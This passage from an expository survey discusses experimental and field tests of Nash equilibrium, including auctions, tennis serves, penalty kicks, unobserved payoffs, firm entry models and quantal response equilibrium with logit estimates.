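| Penalty *R* | Average number named in the last three rounds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 195 |
| 10 | 186 |
| 20 | 119 |
| 25 | 138 |
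| 50 | 85 |
| 80 | 81 |

With a penalty of 5, the average rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 by the fifth, so people moved further from equilibrium as they gained experience.

In another of Goeree and Holt's games, adapted from the economist David Kreps, about two-thirds of the Column players chose an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium. That action pays 30 cents for certain. Column's three other actions each appear in some equilibrium, but they could pay at most 20 cents more and could lose Column a dollar or more. To test whether players were simply avoiding losses, Goeree and Holt added $3 to every payoff and ran the game again with new players, and 64% still chose the action that equilibrium rules out.

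Results from auctions are similar. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to her is a dominant strategy for each bidder, meaning that she can never do better with another bid, whatever her rivals do. Suppose the item is worth $50 to her. Bidding $60 instead of $50 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $50 and $60, and then she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her. If she bids $40, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and she loses an item she could have bought for less than $50. Velez and Brown report that in two sets of experiments, by Kagel and Levin (1993) and by Li (2017), dominant-strategy play is "consistently below 30%".

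This is a serious failure of a simple prediction, but not necessarily of Nash equilibrium, because second-price auctions have other equilibria. If two bidders know that the item is worth $50 to one and $30 to the other, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid $60 and the second to bid nothing. The first wins for free, and the second could win only by paying $60. To reject Nash equilibrium itself, a researcher would have to show that the bids don't fit any equilibrium.

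Velez and Brown interpret the auction results in terms of how much players lose by choosing badly. In their three-by-two game from the previous section, Player 1 is almost indifferent among her actions as long as Player 2 nearly always avoids the bad action. They find it plausible that Player 2, who has a lot to lose, will be careful and Player 1 will be careless, though Player 1 should still choose better actions more often than worse ones.

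### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Because students in a laboratory have only an hour or two to learn a game and play for small prizes, Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis players, who have spent years learning theirs. They used ten important men's matches, mostly Grand Slam finals. They treated each combination of server and side of the court in each match as a separate game, which gave them 40 games and 3,026 first serves.

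Servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right, close to the equal rates that equilibrium requires. Walker and Wooders could reject equality at the 5% level in one of the 40 games, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. Together, the 40 results were typical of equilibrium play (*p* = 0.85). The same test on O'Neill's card players gave a *p*-value of about one in a hundred trillion.

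Failing to reject a theory supports it only if the test would probably have detected an error. Walker and Wooders examined this with a hypothetical but realistic game in which the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time. If receivers guessed left only half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right, and the test would fail to detect this difference about 42% of the time. It would almost always detect receivers who guessed left only 40% of the time. So the 2001 result rules out large errors by receivers but not moderate ones.

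*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) largely removed that doubt with a much larger sample. The test it uses includes a random element, so the researchers ran it many times and recorded how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. It rejected them in none of the runs for men's first serves, about 45% of runs for women's first serves, and every run for O'Neill's card players, even though the card data contain only 5,250 choices and the women's data contain over 150,000 serves.

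The women's results depended on the receiver's ranking, which makes sense because the receiver's guesses make the two sides equally good for the server to aim at. Gauriot and colleagues decisively rejected equilibrium when the receiver ranked below the median, but were far from rejecting it when she ranked above. They suspect that men face more pressure to guess well because the serve matters more in men's tennis, where the server wins 64% of points, compared with 58% in women's.

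The prediction that players choose serve directions independently over time did less well. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016) reported in *Nash at Wimbledon*, an earlier version of the study, that both men and women changed direction too often for their serves to be independent, women more so than men.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024, in print January 2025), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about win rates. They added a third serve direction, straight at the receiver's body, and allowed the chance of winning to depend on the score and on where the previous two first serves had gone. A server may hit a spot better if he has just hit it, or the receiver may return a serve better if he has just seen one like it. In equilibrium, every direction has to be equally good after every such history. They rejected this for most of the elite men they studied, including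 Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

The two tennis results can both be right. Suppose a player wins 60% of points when he serves to the same side as last time and 70% when he switches. If he chooses each side half the time at random, he wins 65% of points on each side. Gauriot and colleagues would find nothing wrong, although he could win 70% by alternating, at least until the receiver noticed.

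Anderson and colleagues estimate that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. The estimate assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before, though they say a receiver would eventually learn such a strategy. A strategy picked for its high estimated win rate may also owe some of that rate to luck in the data, but Anderson and colleagues checked for this and still found significant gains. Even so, the evidence that servers depart from equilibrium is stronger than the evidence about how much this lowers their chance of winning.

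Their model also casts doubt on one of the earlier criticisms of tennis players. If the last serve changes the odds on the next one, a player in equilibrium may have good reason to consider it, so correlated serves don't prove that he is playing badly. This reasoning doesn't apply to O'Neill's players, because the cards in one round had no effect on the next.

Studies of football penalties also favour equilibrium, but with much less data. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 kicks and found that scoring rates were statistically the same across players' strategies and that choices were independent over time. According to Gauriot and colleagues, he could reject equal scoring rates for only 2 of 22 kickers. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) tested looser predictions on 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues. They found, for example, that kickers chose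 the centre more often than goalkeepers did, as predicted.

Individual kickers don't take enough penalties for a precise test. Suppose a kicker scores 85% of the time on one side and 75% on the other. A researcher would need about 250 kicks to each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Palacios-Huerta included players with as few as 30 kicks in total. Pooling the kickers helps, and he reports that his tests have substantial power, but Gauriot and colleagues raise another problem with pooling. A kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so his kicks aren't repetitions of a single game.

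Researchers also disagree about whether athletes can transfer the skill to games outside their sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional footballers played abstract laboratory games according to equilibrium. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) couldn't replicate this, and Wooders (2010) argued that the original data were themselves inconsistent with equilibrium. Results also vary by sport. In their review of the field, Anderson and colleagues find strong evidence against equilibrium in play-calling in American football and pitch placement in baseball.

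### Random errors and systematic shifts

Adding a fixed rate of random choice, as researchers often do, explains only some of these failures. In the matching game with *X* = 9, a 20% rate of random choice would raise Column's predicted share of Left from 10% to 18%, close to the 23% in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions. But Row's predicted share of Up is already 50%, and random choice leaves it there, so no rate of random choice can account for Row choosing Up 64% of the time.

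The traveler's dilemma shows the same thing more clearly. People who picked numbers at random would average 240. If 20% did so and the rest named 180, the equilibrium choice, the average would be 192, which is close to the 201 that Goeree and Holt found with the large penalty. With the small penalty the average was 280, but no mixture of equilibrium and random play can average more than 240.

In O'Neill's game, much of the error looks like scatter around the equilibrium, since individuals missed in both directions and the overall average for the Joker was close to the predicted 40%. But a player who picks cards at random plays the Joker only 25% of the time, so random choice should pull the average below 40% in both roles, yet the Player 2s were above it.

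Some systematic errors, such as switching too often or preferring a position on the screen, have little to do with payoffs. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, found that people in a matching experiment tended to choose whichever action was at the top. This bias could be mistaken for an own-payoff effect if the larger reward were always at the top, but it can't explain why 92% of Row players chose Bottom when Goeree and Holt lowered the reward for Top.

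The own-payoff effect and behavior in the traveler's dilemma can be explained only if players' errors depend on how much payoff they lose by making them, or if players' real payoffs differ from the ones the experimenter wrote down.

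## What if the researcher does not observe the payoffs exactly?

An experimenter decides how much money each outcome pays, but Nash equilibrium concerns the players' utility, which she can't see. Researchers usually assume that a player's utility is the money that player receives, so any test of equilibrium also tests that assumption. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that this makes most laboratory claims that people violate Nash equilibrium premature. He complains that experimenters take great care over the rules of a game but make little effort to find out what the players want.

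### Equilibrium and the assumption about money

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payments are as follows, with Row's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
| **Defect** | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

Defecting earns a player a dollar more whatever the other does. If utility is money, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, so a single cooperative choice contradicts the theory.

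Now suppose Row values each dollar that Column receives at 40 cents. If Column cooperates, Row gets $4.20 worth of utility from cooperating and $4 from defecting. If Column defects, the figures are $1.60 and $1.40. Row should therefore cooperate in either case, as should anyone who values the other person's dollar at more than a third of their own. An altruist who cooperates is playing an equilibrium strategy, while a selfish person who cooperates is making a mistake, but the researcher sees the same choice from both. She can reject the combination of equilibrium and selfishness, but she can't tell which of the two is false. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, tested altruism as one of the two leading explanations of cooperation in such experiments, the other being that players build a reputation.

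Weibull's example is a small ultimatum game. A proposer either splits a sum of money equally or offers the responder 10%. The responder can reject the 10% offer, leaving both with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder will accept 10%, and the proposer, expecting this, will offer it. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan would be a best response at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. But in such experiments, many proposers offer a sizable share and many responders reject small offers.

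The prediction assumes that the responder prefers a little money to none and acts on that preference, that the proposer knows both, and that the proposer wants the larger share and acts accordingly. Weibull notes that the first assumption is false for many people. If the responder would rather reject a 10% offer, and the proposer knows it, then subgame perfection predicts an equal split, so the equal splits that seemed to refute the theory would support it.

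But a researcher who is free to choose the utilities after seeing the data can use this defence to explain away any departure from equilibrium. Chambers and colleagues point out that players who are indifferent between all outcomes are in equilibrium whatever they do. So the defence is only useful if the utilities have to pass a separate test.

Weibull suggests measuring the payoffs by asking people to rank the ways a game could go, then applying the theory to the game those rankings define. But a responder who expects the proposer to see her ranking has a reason to claim that she would reject a low offer, even if she wouldn't. Some people may also be generous only towards generous people, so the same rules and payments could define two different games, depending on what the players believe about each other. Researchers can also compare specific theories of what people want, as Miettinen,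 Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) did with six utility functions in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*.

The objection is stronger against some experiments than others. In O'Neill's card game, anyone who would rather win the nickel than let the opponent win it has the same best responses as a selfish player, so moderate altruism can't explain those results.

In the matching game, by contrast, a little altruism makes a big difference. In the version where Row can earn 90 or 10 cents, suppose Column values each of Row's cents at a twentieth of a cent. Column now gets 4.5 cents' worth of utility when the result is Up and Left, where before there was nothing. If Row plays Up with probability *p*, Column is indifferent when

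4.5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 63%. This is within the range that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber observed, and far enough from 50% to account for most of Row's apparent error. But Column's predicted share of Left is still 10%, when the observed share was about 23%, and altruism on Row's part would only lower the prediction.

Curved utility for money could raise it, if Row valued 90 cents only about three times as much as 10 cents. But the researcher would then have matched two frequencies by adjusting two numbers, which does not test the explanation. To test it, she would need to keep those numbers fixed and predict how the same people play another game. For example, if the large reward were four times the small one, Column's altruism would imply that Row plays Up about 54% of the time.

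### Three sources of uncertainty

Outside the laboratory, the researcher doesn't even set the money payments. Signorino studies what happens when the researcher has only an estimate of each player's utility and treats the rest of it as random. The results depend on which players, if any, also don't know the random part.

Suppose the first mover in his two-player game is a country that can leave a dispute alone or make a demand, and the second is a neighbour that can then resist or give way. Signorino uses these numbers in an illustration (the story is added here):

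| Outcome | First country | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | – |
| Demand, neighbour resists | −10 | 0 |
| Demand, neighbour gives way | 1 | 0.5 |

If these are the exact payoffs and everyone knows them, a successful demand is certain.

Signorino then adds a random amount to the payoffs in one of three ways:

- With **regressor error**, the countries know all the payoffs exactly and only the researcher is missing something.
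- With **private information**, each country knows its own payoffs but only the average and spread of the other's.
- With **agent error**, the random amount belongs to an action, and represents a misperception or a slip in carrying it out. The quantal response equilibrium makes this assumption.

Suppose the random amounts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of √2. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

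Under regressor error, a successful demand happens when the neighbour truly prefers giving way and the first country truly prefers that outcome to leaving things alone. The researcher multiplies the two probabilities:

Φ(0.5/√2) × Φ(1/√2) = 0.638 × 0.760 = 0.485.

Under private information, the neighbour still gives way with probability 0.638. But the first country can't tell whether this neighbour is one of those that will. Using the average payoffs, it expects 0.638 × 1 + 0.362 × (−10) = −2.98 from making a demand. It makes one only if its own hidden payoffs are high enough to outweigh that. The relevant combination of hidden payoffs has a variance of 0.362² + 0.638² + 1 = 1.54, so the probability of a successful demand is

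Φ(−2.98/√1.54) × 0.638 = 0.008 × 0.638 = 0.005.

The probability is therefore nearly a half in one case and one in 200 in the other, even though the observed payoffs and the amount of randomness are the same. A country that knows its neighbour's payoffs makes demands only when they will succeed, but one that has to guess could make a demand and fail. With average payoffs, it would be risking a loss of 10 to gain 1, so it would need to be 91% sure of success.

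| Who is uncertain | No demand | Demand, resists | Demand, gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Only the researcher | 51.5% | almost 0% | 48.5% |
| Each country, about the other's payoffs | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Each country, about the other's errors | 98.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

With these payoffs, the probability that a demand meets resistance is 0.3% under private information and less than one in a trillion under regressor error. Observing one such dispute would therefore raise the likelihood of private information relative to regressor error by a factor of about ten billion.

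In practice the researcher has to estimate the payoffs, and assuming the wrong source of uncertainty distorts her estimates. Suppose the countries have private information, but she assumes that they know each other's payoffs and only she is uncertain. Demands occur in 0.8% of disputes. If she has the neighbour's payoffs right, her model can reproduce the frequencies of all three outcomes exactly, but only by giving the first country a payoff of −3.4 from making a demand, whether or not the neighbour resists. The true payoffs are −10 if the neighbour resists and 1 if it doesn't. She would conclude that the first country dislikes even a successful demand and doesn't care how the neighbour responds, and she couldn't detect the error from those frequencies.

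If the observed payoffs vary between disputes, the models are no longer interchangeable, but using the wrong one still gives misleading results. Signorino simulated 2,500 samples of 2,000 observations from a game with private information and fitted all three models to them. The agent-error model came very close to the truth. The regressor-error model gave biased estimates, and its largest errors in predicting outcomes grew as the observed payoffs became more important relative to the hidden ones. He warns against always treating private information as the safer assumption, because that assumption would mislead in the same way if the players knew each other's payoffs.

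Signorino shows that all three assumptions lead to the same formula for a person who makes one choice and has no opponent, such as the commuter choosing between bus and train.

### Harsanyi's disturbed payoffs

Private information also offers an explanation for an old puzzle about mixed strategies: why players who are indifferent between two actions would mix them in exactly the right proportions. John Harsanyi (1973) suggested in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* that nobody needs to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows, and each player does what is best given those payoffs, so the choices look random to an opponent or a researcher.

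Harsanyi let the disturbance be different for every combination of actions. A simpler version attaches it to one action. In the matching game with payoffs of 9 and 1, suppose Row gets a private bonus for playing Up, which is equally likely to be any number between −*e* and *e*. Column gets a similar bonus for playing Left. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row plays Up whenever 9*q* plus the bonus is more than 1 − *q*. Similarly, Column plays Left whenever 1 − *p* plus the bonus is more than *p*. Each side's frequency must be consistent with the other's, and solving the two conditions together gives

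*p* = 1/2 + 2*e*/(5 + *e*²) and *q* = (1 + *e*²)/(10 + 2*e*²).

| Largest bonus, *e* | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 10% |

With *e* = 0.1, Row plays Up if the bonus is above about −0.008 and Down if it is below. Row is indifferent only if the bonus is exactly at the cutoff, which has probability zero, and otherwise has a strict best reply. As the disturbances shrink, the frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi proved that the same happens for the equilibria of almost all games.

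His argument makes mixed equilibria more believable, but it does little to reconcile them with the data. If the disturbances are tiny, the predictions are practically the same as before, so the same experiments reject them. Larger disturbances do produce an own-payoff effect, with Row playing Up more than half the time. But if *e* is about 0.36, which gives the 64% observed for Row, Column should play Left only 11% of the time. Allowing different disturbances for the two players would match both players' observed frequencies, but Row's bonuses would have to range up to about 4.6, half the large reward. With no restrictions on the disturbances, such a theory can fit any frequencies.

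The disturbances also have to change from round to round. If each person's disturbances were permanent, that person would always choose the same action, and only the population would look mixed, but O'Neill's players each used a mixture of cards.

### Firms deciding whether to enter a market

Similarly, economists who study competition can see which firms operate in a town, but usually not what those firms earn there or what the firms that stayed out would have earned. In the entry models that Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss developed around 1990, the firms know one another's profits and the researcher doesn't. Signorino's term for this is regressor error.

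Suppose two firms are considering entering a town. A firm earns 1 + *u* if it enters alone and −1 + *u* if both enter, where *u* is a local factor, such as a cheap site, that both firms know about. A firm that stays out earns zero. Each firm has its own *u*, drawn independently and equally likely to be anything between −2 and 2. A firm never enters if its *u* is below −1 and always enters if its *u* is above 1, each of which happens a quarter of the time. In between, it enters only if the other stays out.

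When both firms are in that middle range, which happens a quarter of the time, the game has two pure equilibria. Firm A can enter while firm B stays out, or the other way round. Even a researcher who knew both values of *u* couldn't predict which would happen.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither enters | 6.25% |
| Both enter | 6.25% |
| Only A enters | between 31.25% and 56.25% |
| Only B enters | between 31.25% and 56.25% |

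The lower limits count the towns where that outcome is the only equilibrium. The upper limits add all the ambiguous towns. The two ranges aren't independent, because exactly one firm must enter in 87.5% of towns.

Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the ambiguity by predicting the number of entrants, which is the same in both equilibria. Elie Tamer pointed out in 2003 that this discards information about *which* firm enters. He kept the individual outcomes and treated the model as placing bounds on their probabilities. A researcher could also add a rule for choosing between the equilibria, but if the rule is wrong, so are her estimates. (All of this assumes that firms don't mix. If they did, both might enter an ambiguous town, or neither, and even the number of entrants would be uncertain.)

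Bounds make the theory harder to reject than exact predictions would, but they still rule out many possible entry rates. With the numbers above, the theory would be wrong if both firms entered 20% of towns, or if A alone entered 60%. The theory rules out less if the researcher has to estimate the profits and the distribution of *u* from the same data.

In another type of entry model, each firm's *u* is known only to that firm. Researchers usually assume that *u* has a convenient distribution, such as the normal, so a rejection might mean only that they chose the wrong distribution. Xie (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, shows that equilibrium can be tested without assuming a particular form for either the payoffs or the distribution. The researcher needs a variable that affects one firm's profits but has no direct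 effect on the other's.

Suppose, for example, that B's rent rises and its rate of entry falls from 60% to 40% of comparable towns. A pays a different landlord, so B's rent matters to A only because it changes how likely B is to enter. If A does better when B stays out, and A's beliefs are correct, A should now enter more often. If A's rate of entry stays the same, A hasn't adjusted to B's actual behavior, whatever the exact profits are. The test assumes that the firms' private factors are independent of each other and that A's are unaffected by B's rent.

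### Bids and unseen valuations

In an auction, the researcher observes even less, because a bid depends mainly on how much the item is worth to the bidder, and she can't see that. But equilibrium ties bids to these values closely enough to be testable.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose there are *N* bidders with independent private values from the same distribution, all using the same strategy. *G*(*b*) is the probability that a given rival bids less than *b*, and *g*(*b*) is the density of bids at *b*. A bidder with value *v* chooses *b* to maximise (*v* − *b*)*G*(*b*)^(*N*−1), the profit from winning times the chance of winning. Setting the derivative to zero gives

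*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*) / [(*N* − 1)*g*(*b*)].

Everything on the right can be estimated from bids, so the researcher can work backwards from each bid to the value that would justify it. In equilibrium, people with higher values bid more, so the calculated values should rise with the bids.

Suppose there are two bidders. A rival bids below $10 with probability 0.20, and the density there is 0.02 per dollar, so a bid of $10 implies a value of $20. If the probability at $11 is 0.25 and the density is 0.10, a bid of $11 implies a value of only $13.50. No distribution of values could produce these bids in equilibrium, because someone with a value of $13.50 shouldn't outbid someone with a value of $20.

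*Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to other games in which players have private types. In some of these games, every distribution of actions that the paper's framework allows passes the test. For example, if people compete for a prize by exerting effort, and the cost of effort is linear or increasingly steep, the calculated values always rise with effort. The same is true of contributions to a public good with diminishing benefits.

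They applied the test to auctions for paving contracts, where the lowest bid wins, so they reversed the formula. They found no strong evidence against equilibrium in California, where researchers generally regard the market as competitive. Sweden and Finland both had bid-rigging cartels in the periods studied. In Sweden, the *p*-value for auctions with five bidders was about 0.04, or just over 0.08 after controlling for the area to be paved. In Finland, the test did not detect any departure from equilibrium.

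This is fairly weak evidence that the test can find cartels. The Swedish result comes from 67 auctions and is one of many that Hsu and colleagues report, and the test missed the Finnish cartel. In their simulations, the test detected one mild departure from equilibrium about 10% of the time with 500 auctions, which is no higher than the maximum rate set for rejecting a true theory. More severe departures were much easier to detect.

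A rejection also wouldn't solve Weibull's problem, because the bidders might be colluding or making mistakes, or the researcher might be wrong to assume that their values are independent.

Bidders may also know something about a project that the researcher doesn't, such as the state of the ground. Hsu and colleagues argue that their inequalities still hold after averaging over such hidden differences, so the same test applies. A calculation suggests that this requires further conditions. Suppose half of all two-bidder auctions have *G*(*b*) = *b*^20, with most bids near the top of the range from 0 to 1, and the other half have *G*(*b*) = *b*^0.2, with most bids near the bottom. Within each kind, the calculated values rise with the bids, as the test requires. But if the researcher pools the two, a bid of 0.6 implies a value of about 3.6 and a bid of 0.95 implies a value of about 1.1, so she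 would wrongly find a violation. Pooling causes the same problem in Nash's game of picking the same option.

### When preferences are completely unobserved

In the most extreme case, the researcher knows which actions were available and which ones people chose, but knows nothing about their preferences. One outcome from a single game can't refute Nash equilibrium in this case, because everyone might have liked that outcome best. To test the theory, she needs to see the same players in several related games.

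If both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and this is an equilibrium, then Row must prefer mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator, assuming Row is never indifferent. If Column then loses the option to defect, Row chooses between exactly those two outcomes and should cooperate again. If Row defects instead, no fixed ranking of the outcomes can make both choices equilibria. The altruist who values Column's dollar at 40 cents would cooperate again, so the data could now contradict the claim that Row is altruistic.

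Yves Sprumont developed tests of this kind in 2000. He supposed that the researcher could see what a group chose from a whole family of games, made by removing some of the players' actions. Two requirements are easy to derive:

- If an outcome is an equilibrium and the game shrinks without removing it, it must still be an equilibrium. Taking away other actions can't give anyone a new reason to deviate.
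- If an outcome is an equilibrium when Row can choose Top or Middle, and also when Row can choose Top or Bottom, it must be an equilibrium when Row can choose any of the three. Row has already had the chance to make each of the possible deviations.

The first requirement is difficult to check if the researcher sees only one outcome from each game, because a group might move to a different equilibrium in the smaller game even though the old one is still available. Chambers and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the researcher sees some, but not necessarily all, of the outcomes a group might choose. They also assume that players are never indifferent between outcomes. Otherwise, any behavior could be explained by saying that the players were indifferent among all of them.

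They prove that under these conditions a researcher can restate Nash equilibrium as universal claims about observable choices. The test is also "effective", meaning that a computer can find any contradiction in a finite number of steps. If Row has three actions and Column has two, there are six outcomes, which each player could rank in 720 ways. A computer can try every combination of the two players' rankings. If no combination makes all the observed choices equilibria, the theory is wrong. Mixed strategies are harder to test this way because they depend on how *much* a player prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking doesn't include.

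These tests work only if people's preferences stay the same when the available actions change, and they may not. Row might cooperate to reward Column for choosing to cooperate, but see nothing to reward when Column had no choice. Weibull cites experiments by Armin Falk and colleagues on small ultimatum games, in which the responder's willingness to reject an unequal offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The evidence suggests that more responders would accept an offer of 10% if the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing.

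## What if players make mistakes?

A researcher who is sure of the payoffs can instead drop the assumption that players always choose their best action. Random choice at a fixed rate can't produce the own-payoff effect, so players have to make an error less often the more it reduces their payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built an equilibrium theory with this property in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*.

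Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) takes its model of how people choose from psychology. The model was inspired by experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. As Goeree and colleagues explain in their primer, people tended to pick the more intense one, but their answers were more random when the difference was small. In a QRE, expected payoffs take the place of brightness or loudness.

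### Adding a disturbance to each action

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) sets out the construction for any finite game. Here it is for the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1, where Row plays Up with probability *p* and Column plays Left with probability *q*.

1. Work out what each action is worth. Row expects 9*q* from Up and 1 − *q* from Down.
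2. Add a random disturbance with mean zero to each action. Row now compares 9*q* + ε₁ with 1 − *q* + ε₂, and the researcher sees neither disturbance.
3. Let Row choose whichever total is larger. Row plays Up if ε₂ − ε₁ is at most 10*q* − 1, which happens with probability *F*(10*q* − 1), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of ε₂ − ε₁. This rule for turning expected payoffs into probabilities is Row's quantal response function.
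4. Do the same for Column, who plays Left with probability *F*(1 − 2*p*) if the disturbances have the same distribution.
5. Require each player's expected payoffs to reflect what the other really does, so that *p* = *F*(10*q* − 1) and *q* = *F*(1 − 2*p*) hold together.

Any pair (*p*, *q*) that solves both equations is a QRE. The last step keeps Nash equilibrium's assumption that players have correct beliefs about how their opponents play. The players choose noisily, but they know exactly how noisy their opponents are and take it into account.

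The players' responses to any point on the square of frequencies form a point on the same square. If the disturbances have a continuous distribution, nearby points lead to nearby responses, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution, a point to which the players respond with the same frequencies. The same argument works with more players and actions. The matching game has exactly one solution. If Row plays Up more often, Column plays Left less often, which makes Up less attractive to Row. Row's response therefore falls as *p* rises, so it can equal *p* only once.

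Haile and colleagues prove that a QRE with loosely restricted disturbances can fit any behaviour, so researchers have to assume something about the disturbances. They usually assume that these are independent draws from the extreme value distribution. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), which is the logit form. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(λ × its advantage in expected payoff). If λ is 1, an advantage of one unit gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and two units gives 7.4 to 1. Players with λ = 0 ignore payoffs and choose at random. As λ grows, the disturbances shrink and the players get closer to perfect best responses.

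McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish, and that in almost all games it also selects one Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. At λ = 0 each chooses A half the time, which makes A the better choice. As λ rises, the players choose A more often and approach the equilibrium where both always choose it.

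### Errors or tastes

These equations allow the disturbance to be an error Row makes in calculating what Up is worth, perhaps because careful calculation takes effort. It could also be something Row likes or dislikes about playing Up that the researcher left out of the payoffs. In that case Row is maximising perfectly, and only looks careless to someone who can't see the whole payoff.

Haile and colleagues explain when this second reading is consistent with rational play. Each player's disturbances must be known only to that player and independent of the other players', and everyone must know the payoffs and how the disturbances are distributed. A QRE is then an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, much like Harsanyi's game with disturbed payoffs.

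The two readings imply the same choice frequencies, so choices in a single game can't show which is right. They differ over whether the noise makes players worse off. When Row plays Down although Up has the higher expected payoff, the first reading implies that Row would regret the choice if someone showed Row the calculation, while the second implies that Row would still play Down.

The private-taste reading is also limited because the disturbance belongs to an action, so it has to be the same whatever the opponent does. It can represent the taste of a person who likes pressing the top button, but not that of the altruistic Column in the previous section, who enjoyed playing Left only when Row played Up.

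### The logit path in the matching game

With logit responses, the two conditions for the matching game become

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10*q* − 1))) and *q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2*p*))).

These have no neat algebraic solution, but a computer can solve them for any λ.

| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
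| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | 51% | 10% |

As λ rises, Column's probability of playing Left falls steadily from 50% towards the Nash prediction of 10%. Row's probability of playing Up starts at the Nash prediction, rises far above it, and then comes back. This happens because Row's stakes are nine times as large as Column's. When λ is small, Column barely responds to payoffs and plays Left nearly half the time, while Row already responds strongly to the reward of 9. As λ rises further, Column plays Left less often and Up loses its advantage.

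Row plays Up more than half the time at every positive λ, which is the own-payoff effect. If Row played Up half the time or less, Left would be at least as good as Right for Column, so Column would play Left at least half the time. But then Up would be worth at least 4.5 to Row and Down at most 0.5, so Row would play Up more than half the time, which is a contradiction. In a Nash equilibrium, Column can be indifferent and still play Left only one time in ten, whereas a noisy Column plays Left half the time when indifferent, and less often only if Row plays Up more than half the time.

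### One λ or several

Logit QRE therefore predicts the direction of the error correctly, but its size less accurately. Goeree and colleagues fitted it to Ochs's three matching games and estimated a noise level equivalent to λ of about 1.5. At that value, the model predicts that Row plays Up 89% of the time when the large reward is 9 and 73% when it is 4. Row actually responded less strongly to the reward than the model predicted.

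The experiment with rewards of 90 and 10 cents raises a similar problem. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999), the working-paper version of that study, tests what logit QRE implies about the size of payoffs. In the 90-cent game, Row played Up about 64% of the time and Column played Left about 23%, and no single λ gives both frequencies. With payoffs in units of ten cents, a λ of 1.6 gives Column's frequency, but Row should then play Up 88% of the time. Row's 64% requires either a λ of about 0.15, with Column playing Left 49% of the time, or a λ of about 7.6, with Column playing Left 11% of the time.

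The conclusion a researcher draws from this depends on how she estimates λ. *The missing manual* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares two methods. In the first, she solves for the equilibrium at each λ and picks the λ that makes the data most likely. In the second, she calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies, then fits the logit formula to the choices. If the model is correct, the two methods should agree once she has enough data. But they give very different results for the rounded frequencies above, assuming equal numbers of Row and Column choices.

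| | λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for the equilibrium | 5.7 | 68% | 11% |
| Using observed frequencies | 0.6 | 69% | 46% |
| Data | – | 64% | 23% |

Fitting the players separately by the second method gives a λ of 0.44 for Row and 4.3 for Column. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey and colleagues rejected a common λ for both players and proposed a model that lets it differ, which fitted significantly better. In one version, players differ in λ and each believes that everyone else is exactly like them.

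It is odd, though, that people who happened to play Column would be ten times as sensitive to money as people who happened to play Row. Most of the gap disappears if we measure payoffs relative to each player's own largest reward, 90 cents for Row and 10 cents for Column. λ is then 4.0 for Row and 4.3 for Column. This calculation uses only two frequencies from one game, but it suggests that players respond to payoff differences relative to the stakes rather than to differences in cents.

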